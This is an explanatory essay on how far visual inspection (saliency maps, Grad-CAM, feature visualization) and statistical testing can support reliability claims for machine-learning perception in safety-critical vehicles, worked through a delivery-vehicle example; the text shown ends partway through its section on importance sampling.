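# Reliability claims for safety-critical machine learning, and what visual inspection can contribute to them

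## What a reliability statement claims

Reliability engineering deals with how often technical systems fail, and how to know this before an accident. Its basic product is the reliability statement, a claim that a stated kind of failure occurs no more often than a stated rate, under stated operating conditions, with stated confidence. Engineers make such statements about reactor protection systems, aircraft controls and railway signals. Safety-critical equipment now also uses machine learning, in which a computer fits a program's behaviour to example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In cars, for example, neural networks (learned programs with millions of adjustable numbers) detect pedestrians and other obstacles in camera images. Engineers can look at a network's outputs, or at pictures that represent its inner workings, and be reassured or alarmed by what they see.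 How far this visual inspection can support a reliability statement depends on what the statement contains.

As an example with invented numbers, a driverless delivery vehicle uses a neural network to detect obstacles in camera images. The operator will accept at most 1 missed obstacle in 10,000 encounters. The reliability statement might read, "On dry city streets, by day and by night, at up to 50 km/h, the detector misses no more than 1 obstacle in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence."

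### Failure, rate and conditions

Counting misses requires first defining a miss. A camera delivers several images a second, and a detector that overlooks a pedestrian in one image may find her in the next, well before the vehicle has to brake. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, give a braking distance of 29 metres from 50 km/h and propose measuring pedestrian detection separately in distance bands such as 10–20 and 30–50 metres. For the delivery vehicle, a miss could then mean that the detector has not reported the obstacle by the time it is 30 metres away.

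A network's miss rate per image can be very different from its miss rate per encounter. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and its published requirements use both units. The network may overlook pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7% of cases. Separately, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Suppose a network overlooks pedestrians in exactly 7% of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in five images running about 1.7 times in a million. If they all fell on the same few people, say those in dark coats at dusk, it would miss 7 people in 100 in all five images. The per-image figure is compatible with either. Si and colleagues make the optimistic assumption of independence in an example where a two-out-of-three vote over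 frames raises a detector's accuracy from 90.2% to 97.3%, but successive frames of one street scene are rarely close to independent.

The rate can be a failure probability per demand, for equipment that acts when called on, or a failure rate per hour or per mile, for equipment that works continuously. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives an example of a per-demand target, the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear plant; for aircraft flight control the target can be one failure in a billion hours. For the delivery vehicle, each encounter with an obstacle is a demand. If a vehicle meets ten obstacles an hour, 1 miss in 10,000 encounters is one miss per 1,000 hours. A fleet of 100 such vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would average one miss a day.

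A network's failures can be described with probabilities even though a trained network usually gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. Littlewood explains why for software in general. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but failures are still uncertain because nobody knows when the next such input will arrive.

That makes the conditions of use part of the number. Engineers describe them at two levels. The operational design domain sets the boundary, the roads, weather and speeds for which they built the system. SMIRK's is deliberately tiny: single-lane rural asphalt, clear daytime weather, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and never more than one pedestrian. The operational profile adds how often each situation occurs inside the boundary. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components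 in System Assurance*, build the profile into their definition of the failure probability λ of an image classifier:

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is a possible input, I(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. So λ is the total probability of the inputs on which the network fails.

A change of profile can make a reliability statement false even if the network does not change. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector misses 1 obstacle in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 by night. If 5% of encounters happen at night, the overall miss rate is about 0.6 in 10,000, which is within the limit. If the operator moves deliveries to the evening and 20% of encounters happen at night, the rate rises to about 2.1 in 10,000 and exceeds the limit, even though both schedules lie within the same design domain.

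For the same reason, covering the domain is different from sampling the profile. SMIRK's developers generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians on a regular grid of walking speeds, crossing angles and distances. The grid deliberately includes unusual parts of the domain, but it gives a person running across at a sharp angle the same weight as one walking slowly straight across. A failure percentage over the grid therefore does not estimate the probability of failure in use. Littlewood reports a similar difficulty at Sizewell B, where the testing behind the safety evaluation was intensive but not statistically representative of real demands, so assessors could not base a direct reliability claim on it.

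### Sample size and confidence

Suppose the detector's true miss probability is p and its encounters are independent. It gets through one encounter without a miss with probability 1 − p, and through n encounters with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean test means something only if a detector at or beyond the limit would seldom produce one. Allowing 5% for luck gives

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, hence n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

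The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. With p = 0.0001, the exact answer is 29,956 encounters without a miss. Littlewood's figure for 99% confidence in the same limit is about 46,000.

The 29,956 encounters have to be independent. SMIRK's camera, which runs at ten frames a second, collects that many images in fifty minutes, but they are not all independent encounters. Passing the same parked lorry every morning for a year also provides much less information than 365 independent encounters would. If the delivery vehicle meets ten obstacles an hour, it would need about 3,000 hours of driving to collect 29,956 encounters.

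With even one miss in those 29,956 encounters, the engineers can no longer make the claim. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a result this good or better has a 5% chance, and one miss raises it to about 1.6 in 10,000. The engineers could extend the test to roughly 47,400 encounters, and if there were no further misses, the bound would nominally return to 1 in 10,000. But if they decide to extend the test only after seeing the first result, a detector whose true miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If they retrain the network to fix the miss, Littlewood's conservative rule for repaired software treats it as a new program, and the count restarts from zero.

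A good detector can also fail the test. One that misses 1 obstacle in 100,000, a tenth of the miss rate the operator allows, still has about a one-in-four chance of missing at least one obstacle during the test.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the detector missed more than 1 obstacle in 10,000, a run of this length without a miss would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the detector on the vehicle meets its limit. Calculating that probability also requires a judgment of how plausible good and bad detectors were before the test, which Bayesian methods include. Littlewood cites a Bayesian result that, after a system has run for some number of hours without failing, one can claim only a 50% chance that it will run as long again without failing.

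The 95% is also unrelated to the confidence score that a network attaches to each detection, which Si and colleagues point out does not match the real probability that the detection is correct. The calculation accounts only for chance in which test cases were sampled. If the test streets were easier than the delivery routes, the calculation would still give the same result, but the conclusion would be wrong.

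### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Developers of image classifiers commonly report accuracy, the share of a test set that the network gets right. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, distinguishes accuracy, which it defines as closeness to the true values, from reliability, which is performing as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. NIST wants accuracy figures to come with test sets that represent the expected use, which amounts to asking for the operational profile. ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of labelled photographs, does not represent what any vehicle would meet on its route. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies expert committee, describes a 5% error rate on ImageNet as excellent and contrasts it with the failure rates below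 one in a billion that safety standards can require of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a share of photographs and the other a rate in operation, but it shows how large the gap is.

Even a correct reliability figure does not determine how many failures will occur over a limited period of use. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) makes this point about error rates in general. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 obstacles has a 37% chance of missing none of the next 10,000 and a 26% chance of missing two or more.

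Safety is different from reliability. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. A detector that reports an obstacle in every image never misses one, but a vehicle that obeys it will either not move or brake hard in front of a lorry. False alarms therefore need a limit as well as misses. Si and colleagues treat false alarms mainly as a matter of passenger comfort. SMIRK's hazard analysis rates needless braking as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract, which seems the better judgment for any road with traffic behind. The same analysis rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, but this doesn't apply to the delivery vehicle, which has no driver. Dong and colleagues treat a safety claim as a reliability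 claim restricted to the failures that matter for safety. The statistics are the same, but choosing those failures requires a judgment about safety.

A miss by the detector also does not always lead to a collision. Engineers trace the connection with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures cause the system to fail. They also use it in reverse to divide a tolerable accident rate into targets for the parts, and a figure like the operator's 1 in 10,000 would normally come from this exercise. The targets depend heavily on how the components are combined. If the delivery vehicle also had a laser scanner that missed 1 obstacle in 1,000 and could brake independently of the camera, both devices would have to fail together. This would happen once in 10 million encounters if their failures were independent. If the scanner failed whenever the camera did, it would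 happen once in 10,000, and the scanner would add nothing. Littlewood's evidence gives little reason to expect independence, because separately written programs for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. SMIRK, by contrast, brakes only if its radar first finds an object, its network then recognises a pedestrian, and a further check accepts the image as familiar. A failure at any stage can stop the braking, so the system can be less reliable than its network.

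### A missing specification

With conventional software, an engineer would look up the word "obstacle" in the specification, a document that fixes the right output for every permitted input. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, note that the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, assumes that this document exists and is complete, and they ask what it would contain for recognising a pedestrian. People seem to understand such categories partly through examples, and rules capture them only in part. Their earlier paper with Queiroz suggests that the task may be "inherently unspecifiable". It gives a partial rule, that a pedestrian is under nine feet tall, which helps to reject false detections but does little to find a missed person.

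Problems start with edge cases. *PCICF* (2025), on classifying pedestrian crossings, mentions detection algorithms that ignore a skateboard because it moves faster than the walkers in the training data. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so failing to detect a person who has fallen in the road would not breach them. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that the specification list poses, activities, clothing, lighting and degrees of concealment, with a required detection range and permitted uncertainty for each driving scenario. This is an improvement, but a list can still omit cases.

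Salay and Czarnecki argue that training examples cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification covers an unlimited set of inputs, while a training set is finite and nobody can guarantee that it represents the rest. They also estimated how much of established practice still applies by going through the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 and weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods of either kind remained usable, even for a program that people can read. With a specification but an unreadable program, 97% of the testing methods remained usable, but only 26% of the verification methods. Learned perception tends to have both problems. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites the conclusion that perception is not fully verifiable and that its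 testing is in general incomplete.

Statistical testing needs only a verdict on each encounter that occurs, not a full specification. But at the miss rates in question, disagreement about those verdicts becomes a problem. If human judges disagree about 1 encounter in 1,000 (for example, over whether a plastic bag was an obstacle), about 30 of the 29,956 encounters will be disputed, and a single miss is enough to fail the test.

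### Sources of evidence

In visual inspection, a person judges the network from its outputs or from pictures that represent its workings. Statistical testing counts failures in a sample of encounters drawn to match the operational profile. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, but that property may fall short of correctness. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust to small changes in the image. Operating records count failures in vehicles already on the road. Evidence about the development process shows how carefully people built the system, but Littlewood found surprisingly little data connecting such care to the resulting reliability. Safety engineers usually combine several of these kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated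 use. Only statistical testing under operational conditions and operating records measure a failure rate directly. Inferring a rate from the other sources requires a further argument.

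## The case for visual inspection

A test result gives the number of failures in a sample but not the reason for them. Advocates of visual inspection want to know the reason because it affects how a network will perform outside the sample. A network may pass a test by relying on something that accompanies the right answer in the test images, such as a caption in the corner. A person who can see what the network relied on may notice this before anyone uses the network on images without the caption.

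Engineers can inspect a system's outputs, for example by watching a video with the detector's boxes drawn on it or riding along on a demonstration drive. They can also inspect explanations, which are pictures of what influenced those outputs or of what some part of the network responds to. Outputs are the system's actual behaviour, whereas an explanation comes from a further calculation that may be misleading.

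### Watching the outputs

A viewer doesn't need a complete specification to see that a box has slid off a cyclist and onto her shadow. Viewers can also notice faults that nobody thought to define beforehand, such as boxes that flicker whenever the vehicle passes under trees.

A per-image miss rate does not distinguish scattered misses from repeated misses of the same few people, but anyone watching the detector's bounding boxes would soon see the difference. An engineer could also calculate it, but only after someone had thought to check for it.

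Demonstration drives allow visual inspection of the whole vehicle's behavior. NVIDIA, the chip maker, tested PilotNet, a research network that steers a car from camera images, in simulation and then in a test car. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that PilotNet's success was measured by "autonomy", the percentage of time for which the network drove. An autonomy of 98% over an hour leaves 72 seconds of human driving. A passenger would know whether the human took over because the car had drifted slightly or because it was heading for a ditch, but the percentage doesn't record this.

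At ten obstacles an hour, the delivery vehicle has only a few dozen encounters in an afternoon's drive, far fewer than the 29,956 its reliability statement requires. A correct box around a pedestrian also doesn't show whether the network responded to the person or to the painted crossing under her feet. Explanation pictures are meant to distinguish these cases.

### How the pictures are computed

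A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. For any number in the chain, a computer can calculate how much a small change in an earlier number would alter it. This quantity is a derivative, and a gradient is a list of derivatives with respect to many numbers. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights. To make explanation pictures, they keep the weights fixed and calculate gradients with respect to the image or to intermediate results.

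**The gradient saliency map.** A saliency map marks the parts of one input that are supposed to have influenced the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one for a classifier that gives every image I a score S_c(I) for each class c, such as "dog". Close to a particular photograph I₀, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights in that sum are the derivatives

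w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I = I₀.

A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives. The map shows the largest of the three, ignoring its sign:

M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and k is the colour. The computer runs the network forwards once to get the score and backwards once to get every derivative.

A pixel is bright in this map if a small change to it would alter the score a lot. The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in an international competition, with a network that had learned only from labels for whole images. With five guesses allowed per image, their error rate was 46.4%. The winner, which had learned from marked locations, had an error rate of 29.9%.

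The part of an image where a change would most affect a network's score can differ from the part that accounts for the score. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a network that played Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The gradient was strongest beside the ball, where a ball would have changed the network's prediction most, and weaker on the ball itself.

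**Grad-CAM.** Image networks usually contain convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers (activations) that are high wherever a certain pattern occurs. Later layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but still record roughly where they are. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) therefore computes its picture from the last convolutional layer.

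They first measure how much each feature map A^k matters for the score y^c of class c, by averaging the derivatives over all Z cells of the map:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

They then add up the maps, weighted by these averages, and set negative totals to zero:

L^c = max(0, Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

Suppose the class is "car", one map responds to wheels with a weight of 0.5, and another responds to fur with a weight of −0.2. In a cell where the wheel map reads 4 and the fur map reads 3, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and the cell lights up. The result is a coarse heatmap for the chosen class, which the computer enlarges and lays over the photograph. In one widely used network the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so in an image 224 pixels wide each cell stands for a block 16 pixels wide, which can be larger than a distant pedestrian. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the heatmap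 by a sharper, pixel-level gradient picture.

**Feature visualization.** Saliency maps and Grad-CAM each explain the network's response to one photograph. Feature visualization produces a synthetic image that shows what a unit of the network responds to in general. The usual method is activation maximization, a search for the image that drives the unit as high as possible. For the score of a class, Simonyan and colleagues wrote the problem as

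I* = arg max_I [S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²]

The second term penalizes extreme pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The computer starts from a blank or random image, calculates the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Replacing S_c with the activation of an inner unit gives an image of what activates that unit. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 such steps for most of its images.

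Without further constraints, this search mostly produces fine noise that strongly activates the unit but doesn't look like anything a camera would record. Olah and colleagues suppressed the noise by slightly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. They also changed how the search represents the image, which made fine detail form more slowly.

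A simpler alternative is to collect the real photographs that activate the unit most. Olah and colleagues prefer optimization because real photographs contain both what activates the unit and what merely tends to appear beside it. But a single optimized image may show only one facet of what the unit responds to. One of their images suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several dissimilar images for the same unit, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Real photographs that activated the unit supported this reading and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

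### Shortcuts that a test score hides

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in all conditions of use. Researchers often call reliance on shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but had learned to read the questioner's facial expression, and that he failed when he could not see the face.

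The best-known example in image recognition also involves horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had long used to compare systems on 20 kinds of object. One classifier was a deep neural network. The other was an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, which summarizes small patches of the image statistically and applies a linear formula to the summary. On horses they scored almost the same, 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older design. (The measure is average precision, which rewards a classifier for ranking photographs of horses above the rest.)

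Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps for both classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the final score and passes it backwards through the classifier. At each stage it divides the score among the earlier units in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score. The network's largest shares fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on a small tag in the lower left corner naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues report that nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

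They then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show the classifier's behaviour directly, but there would have been little reason to try them without the heatmap.

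The test score could not have revealed the problem, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags. The central argument for inspection is that a test can only count errors that occur in it, and relying on a shortcut causes no errors on data where the shortcut holds.

Suppose everyone in the delivery vehicle's test recordings crosses the road at a painted crossing, and the detector depends on the stripes. It could pass all 29,956 encounters without a miss. If 1% of encounters in service involve people who cross elsewhere, and the detector misses half of them, its miss rate is 50 in 10,000, fifty times the limit. If a few saliency maps showed bright stripes and dark pedestrians, the engineers would have a reason to stage some crossings elsewhere before the vehicle entered service.

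The argument depends on the shortcut also working on the test data. If the engineers had drawn the 29,956 encounters from real deliveries, about 300 would have involved people away from a crossing, and the detector would have missed about 150 of them, so the engineers would not have needed a picture to find the fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that testing on independent data is valid in theory, but they object that test sets are often small and unrepresentative, and that nobody can test every variation of an input. They go too far when they conclude from the horse tags that analysing a model by observing its behaviour does not work, since a test on horse photographs from another source could have exposed the same fault.

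In an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, a separate test set showed that something was wrong with a network, and heatmaps helped to find out what to change. They trained the network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. It did well on further photographs from the search engine, but its accuracy on the separate test set was only 82%. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of photographs the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set reached 90%.

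Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. Their program shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to a common size, groups similar ones, and presents the groups to a person. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, it found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, source tags in upright photographs, and source tags in wide photographs. It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The developers had made photographs square by repeating the border pixels to fill the margins. In aeroplane photographs, this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

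### Predictions from pictures

A picture is more useful as evidence when someone uses it to make a prediction and then checks it. Two older projects did this, one with a network that controls a car and the other with a network that controls a video game character.

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) studied PilotNet, a small network with about 250,000 parameters. PilotNet took a single camera image and produced a steering command, expressed as the inverse of the turning radius. NVIDIA trained it on camera images paired with a human driver's steering, and on altered images that simulated a car out of position, paired with the steering needed to bring it back.

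Their saliency method uses activations instead of gradients. It averages the feature maps within each of the five convolutional layers. It then enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplies it by that layer's average, and repeats this down to the camera image. A region stays bright only if it is active at every level. The method was fast enough to run on the car's own computer, and a monitor in the test car displayed the marked regions.

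The marked regions included lane lines, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the cars parked along its side. A nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing was not marked. The method also marked a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as Bojarski and colleagues knew, had never appeared in the training data.

But the calculation leaves out three further layers, which PilotNet used to turn the extracted features into a steering command. A bright region therefore contains features that the network has detected, but they may not affect the steering. Bojarski and colleagues needed a separate experiment to test whether they did. They widened the marked regions by 30 pixels and then shifted parts of the image sideways in three ways: only the marked regions, only the rest of the image, and everything together. For each kind of shift, they recorded the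 median change in steering over 200 images.

Moving the marked regions changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image, while moving only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the marked regions usually contained what PilotNet steered by. It is weaker evidence about exceptions, because a median over 200 images can hide dozens in which something else controlled the steering. The test also does not show that the cues were good ones. Bojarski and colleagues list roadside bushes among the subtle features that engineers would hardly have thought to program, but bushes could be a misleading shortcut on a road where they stand well back from the edge.

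In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network to play CoinRun, a game in which a character must avoid enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin at the end of each level. They rewarded the network for reaching the coin. From one small image, it chose a move and estimated its chance of completing the level. They then calculated how much each part of an intermediate layer raised or lowered this estimate, and combined the results into a few features. Activation maximization produced only clouds of colour here, so they identified each feature from game images that activated it strongly. Some of the features responded to saws, coins or enemies moving left.

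The agent failed about 1 level in 200. With an interface that displayed the features over the game, Hilton and colleagues could usually explain a failure afterwards. In one case, a moving enemy had briefly hidden a saw, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped into the saw's path. They also found a moment when the network's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because it mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin.

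Explaining failures afterwards is easier than predicting them, so they also tested predictions by editing the network. If a feature detects saws, removing it should make the agent run into saws without affecting its other abilities. They changed the weights so that the next layer no longer received the saw feature, and did the same in a separate copy for the feature that detects enemies moving left. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

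| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The prediction was right about the kind of failure. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in the fourth column.) But it was a much less complete account of how the agent detected saws. When Hilton and colleagues made the saws invisible in the original game, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature therefore caused only about 40% of the extra failures that complete blindness to saws would have caused, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the interface had not identified. The failure rates, including the 12.76%, came from running 10,000 levels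 and could not have been worked out from the pictures.

Hilton and colleagues also found a possible connection between interpretable features and performance on new levels. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed 62–64% of new ones, and two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of their features interpretable. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new ones, and the researchers judged between 70% and 96% of their features interpretable. If this held generally, uninterpretable features could be a warning that a network had memorized its training data. However, Hilton and colleagues call the underlying hypothesis "highly unproven", and the raters could partly guess which agents had seen few levels, which may have biased their judgments.

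### Explanation displays for current driving models

PilotNet was an early end-to-end driving model, a network that turns camera images into a driving decision without separate hand-designed stages. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version that outputs a path for the vehicle instead of a steering angle. Current end-to-end models also plan paths, often using several cameras. Many use attention, which assigns weights to stored pieces of information when the network computes an output. Developers can display these weights as a heatmap with little extra work.

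*Latent-WAM* (2026) includes attention maps over consecutive video frames in four driving scenarios. It reports that attention follows the driving intent and takes this as confirmation that the model selects the relevant parts of the scene. This correlation is reassuring, but it does not show whether the planned path would change if those parts changed.

*VLG-Drive* (2026) measured where the planner's attention went within a grid of image features. The strip along the vehicle's reference path covered 2.19% of the cells and received 12.89% of the attention, about six times its share. The front-left camera received 36.9% of the attention on a command to turn left and 15.1% on a command to turn right, while the front-right camera received 23.6% and 32.8%. To test whether the planner relied on what it attended to, *VLG-Drive* replaced selected features with the average feature from the same camera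 and recalculated the path. The paper concludes that the planner's predictions depend on a small set of cells concentrated along the driving path. The reasoning is the same as in the PilotNet experiment, but this test altered features inside the network instead of moving pixels.

Other displays are for the people in the vehicle. *DriveBLIP2* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2025) highlights important objects in critical video frames and generates a written explanation to help drivers understand the vehicle's decisions. The paper reports better scores than earlier models on several standard measures of text quality. These measure how closely the generated text resembles reference explanations, so a high score does not establish that the text gives the reason for what a particular vehicle did.

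Even researchers who favour visual inspection find the current tools limited. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) argues that a saliency map highlights only the most prominent influence on a driving decision, when there are usually several. A vehicle may slow down for both a red light and a pedestrian, and a map dominated by the light would give little indication of whether the vehicle would have slowed for the pedestrian alone. The paper proposes examining the concepts represented inside the model, and finds that researchers have rarely applied methods for interpreting a model's inner layers, other than attention maps, to end-to-end driving.

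### What its advocates claim

Selvaraju and colleagues expect the purpose of explanations to change as systems improve. Explanations help researchers find failures in weak systems, and help users place the right amount of trust in systems about as good as people. Explanations from systems much better than people could teach people to make better decisions. Selvaraju and colleagues also report that untrained viewers could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by looking at visual explanations, though this does not show how often people find real faults this way. Bojarski and colleagues likewise wanted both to improve PilotNet and to "create trust" that it was attending to the essential cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues make the broadest claim, that explanations help to assess whether a model "delivers reliably" on its intended problem.

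These researchers do not claim that pictures yield a failure rate, and they acknowledge limits on what the pictures explain. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that an ideal explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, but that none is available. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a completely faithful explanation would be a full description of the network, which nobody could read, so any readable picture must leave something out. In 2017 Bojarski and colleagues wrote that PilotNet still needed major improvements before it could drive without human intervention. According to the 2020 account, combining PilotNet with diverse and redundant systems should make driving safer.

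The disclaimers are clearest for feature visualization. Olah and colleagues call it one of the most promising research directions for making networks interpretable, but write, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." The research group Explainable Intelligent Systems adds in an essay that researchers adjust the method until the images make sense to people. The group regards the results as a source of hypotheses about a network, which researchers must then test by other means. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note that others have nevertheless proposed feature visualization for auditing models, but doubt that it explains how networks process natural images.

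## The case for statistical testing

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. A picture may suggest why a detector missed a pedestrian, but supporters of statistical testing argue that only a count of failures can support a rate, and only if the testers know how likely each situation was to be included in the sample. In such a sample, a fault that nobody has imagined turns up about as often as it would in service, and the testers need no theory of how the network works. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add that machine learning rules out most established ways to gain confidence in a program, which makes operational testing more important.

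### Bounds when some encounters fail

A test can support the delivery vehicle's reliability statement even if the detector misses a few obstacles. If it misses k obstacles in n encounters, the 95% upper bound on its miss probability is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n,i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

The left side is the chance of k or fewer misses, and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i encounters are the misses. With k = 0, the equation is the zero-failure formula. Engineers who decide before the test how many misses to allow can solve for n instead. The table gives n for the limit of 1 miss in 10,000, along with the chance of passing for two acceptable detectors.

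| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Detector that misses 1 in 100,000 passes | Detector that misses 1 in 20,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 92% | 31% |
| 3 | about 77,500 | 99% | 46% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | over 99.9% | 77% |

In every row, a detector at or beyond the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The longer tests mainly reduce the chance that a good detector fails through bad luck. A developer can reasonably choose a short test for a detector that is ten times better than the limit, but a detector only twice as good as the limit would probably fail it.

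### Sampling by condition

Difficult conditions can be rare, and a random sample then contains few of them. In a stratified test, engineers sample each condition separately and combine the results:

λ̂ = Σ w_h · k_h / n_h

Here w_h is the share of condition h in the operational profile, n_h is the number of encounters tested in that condition, and k_h is the number of misses among them. The estimate is most precise if each condition's share of the test is proportional to w_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the miss probability in that condition. For the detector that misses 1 obstacle in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 by night, with 5% of encounters at night, this puts about 34% of the test at night. The engineers then need only about 35% as many encounters as in a random sample for the same precision. If the operator later moves deliveries to the evening, the engineers can change the weights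 without repeating the test.

The division of encounters between day and night that is best for estimating a miss rate may not be the best for proving a limit on it. Suppose the engineers run 29,956 encounters, 34% of them at night, and the detector misses nothing. A detector that was perfect at night but missed 1.5 obstacles in 10,000 by day would have a 5% chance of this result, and its overall miss rate would be about 1.45 in 10,000. So the engineers can't claim a limit of 1 in 10,000, although they could if they had run a random sample of the same size with no misses.

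### Importance sampling in simulation

Simulated encounters are cheap, but a plain random simulation still needs a great many of them. If engineers draw n encounters from the operational profile and calculate the share that the detector misses, the standard error of this share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

To estimate a miss rate p with a relative standard error of 10%, the simulation has to produce about 100 misses, which takes about 100/p runs. At 1 miss in 10,000, that is a million runs.

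Importance sampling produces more misses by drawing encounters from a different distribution, q(x), in which difficult situations are more common. Each miss then receives a weight that corrects for this:

λ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(x_i) · Op(x_i)/q(x_i)

I(x) marks failures and Op(x) is the operational profile, as in the definition of λ. The estimate is right on average because q cancels:

∫ I(x) · [Op(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx = λ

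This requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the detector can fail in operation.

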